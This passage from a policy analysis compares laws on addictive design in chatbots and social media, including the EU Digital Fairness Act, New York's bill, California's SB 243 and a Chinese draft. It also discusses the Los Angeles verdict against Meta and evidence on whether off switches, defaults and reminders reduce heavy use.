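| Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act | User could switch it off if it counts as simulating a relationship | Probably not covered |
| New York's S9051B | Banned for minors | Unclear |
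| California's SB 243 | Allowed | Allowed |
| China's draft | Not allowed after a request to leave | Not allowed after a request to leave |

The Chinese draft addresses the more effective tactic because it requires a conversation to end when the user says goodbye, whatever the chatbot writes to keep them talking. This rule is easy to test and would take nothing useful from anyone who wants to leave. The draft would also give the state more control over private conversations, because it prohibits content that threatens national security or social order. Other countries could copy the exit rule without the rest of the draft.

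### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts can also make companies change features by awarding damages. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in a lawsuit by a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. and awarded her $6 million. She had used social media since childhood and, according to testimony that 张 reports, for up to 16 hours a day as a teenager. She blamed the platforms' design for her depression and body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on imagined or slight flaws in their appearance.

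K.G.M.'s lawyers attacked the design of the products, which mattered because American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They also showed the jury a 2015 Meta document about exploiting teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep them on the platform.

The case was a test for many similar lawsuits, but other juries don't have to follow it. Meta takes in about $6 million in revenue every 15 minutes, so one award of that size gives it little reason to change. Clay Calvert, a media law specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, expects that a series of similar verdicts would force companies to rethink their designs. In a separate case, California, Colorado and two other states accuse Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict minors and of hiding the harm. They have asked for $1.4 trillion.

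A verdict also gives designers less guidance than a statute does. The jury decided that these products harmed this woman, but it did not list the features a lawful platform may have. A company could respond by removing autoplay for teenagers, or by adding a warning without knowing whether the next jury would find it sufficient.

### Do off switches and reminders work?

The effect of an off switch depends on how many people use it. In the *Digital addiction* experiment, nearly all participants used the tool for setting time limits, and it saved each of them about 25 minutes a day. But the participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use. If only 5 percent of a platform's ordinary users found a switch and saved as much time, the average saving across all users would be little more than a minute a day.

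A default reaches more people but may do little if they can easily dismiss it. In 2023, TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of an hour a day, which they could bypass with a passcode. NPR's *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024) reports that the company measured a fall in teenagers' average use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day.

Removing the feature is more promising. In the Netflix experiment described earlier, people watched less after turning autoplay off on the researchers' instructions, so the study measured the effect of going without autoplay rather than of being offered a switch. A law that disabled autoplay by default might have a similar effect on people who left the setting alone, though nobody has tested how many would.

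Reminders seem weaker. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting*, Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied gamblers who had played 1,000 games in a row. Only 0.67 percent stopped after a simple message, and 1.39 percent after one that also compared them with other players and corrected common false beliefs about gambling. Chatbot users may be easier to interrupt than gamblers, but there is no reason to expect a large effect.

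Reminders also come late. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, people who typed their messages used it for an average of 4.4 minutes a day, so hardly any of them would have seen California's three-hour notice. The notice is for extreme users, who may need the most help but may also find it easiest to ignore a pop-up.

Even compulsory limits may not reduce heavy use. In 2019, China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, analysed about seven billion hours of play and found no fall in the prevalence of heavy gaming. The data did not identify which players were minors, so the study could have missed a fall among children. Children may also have borrowed adults' accounts.

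This evidence supports Domínguez de Olazábal's main complaint, that an off switch leaves people to protect themselves against features that companies design and test to hold their attention. She compares the switch to cookie banners, which companies made so difficult to get through that people blamed the privacy rules. A badly designed switch could discredit Article 17 in the same way.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, calls "addictive design" a made-up term (ITIF, 2026). It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission cites no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television.

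ITIF is right that the term suggests a diagnosis doctors can't make, but a consumer law doesn't need one, since people can want help limiting their use without being ill. The objection to "excessive" is stronger, because legislators have to say what the use exceeds. They could apply the economists' test of whether people would choose the feature in advance. A feature would fail if users kept turning it off when asked the night before, while books would mostly pass.

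The same test suggests a compromise between an off switch and a general default. A company could ask each person once, at first use, whether they want autoplay or streaks, and apply that answer until they change it. The Digital Fairness Act proposes a similar choice for shopping agents. People would not have to look for a hidden setting, and if a single setting covered the whole phone, they would not see a banner in every app either. Someone who wants a streak to get her out walking could have it from the first day.

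### Age checks, speech and lost support

Laws that protect only minors depend on identifying them, and any reliable age check affects adults too. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a Business Council of New York State memo against an earlier version of the New York bill, argues that the bill's standards conflict because it defines a minor by what the company actually knows but also requires the company to find out users' ages. The version that passed still contains both standards. The duty to check largely overrides the actual-knowledge limit, because a company that avoids learning its users' ages can't lawfully give any of them the features banned for minors.

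The deletion rule and the choice of methods reduce the privacy risk but do not remove it, because a company or its contractor has to handle the data at least briefly. People may be less willing to identify themselves to a chatbot the more they confide in it. In 2026, France's Constitutional Council halted a law banning social media for children under 15. 张 reports that its objections concerned free expression, privacy and the method of verifying age.

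The business council also warns that companies may withdraw or restrict educational tools to comply, which would most harm pupils whose families can't afford a private tutor. The council represents companies that the law would burden, but the AI tutor example shows that its concern is reasonable. Legislators could address much of this concern by letting an AI tutor use information about a pupil's learning difficulties only for teaching.

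Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the State Assembly, argues for it by citing Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes him as saying that lawmakers can no longer look parents in the eye and tell them they are not taking their children's safety seriously. His argument is strongest for the bans on promoting self-harm and encouraging secrecy, which would not stop an AI tutor from doing anything useful. It is weaker for the bans on expressing opinions and on remembering that a pupil gets nervous about exams.

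The ban on opinions is also the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge under the US Constitution. American courts are generally more suspicious of laws that restrict expression than of laws that regulate how a product works. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block most of an earlier California law on addictive feeds for minors, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default, which it treated as a restriction on content. New York may find it easier to defend a rule about an AI tutor's memory than a rule against the tutor expressing opinions, such as a preference for one of a pupil's proofs.
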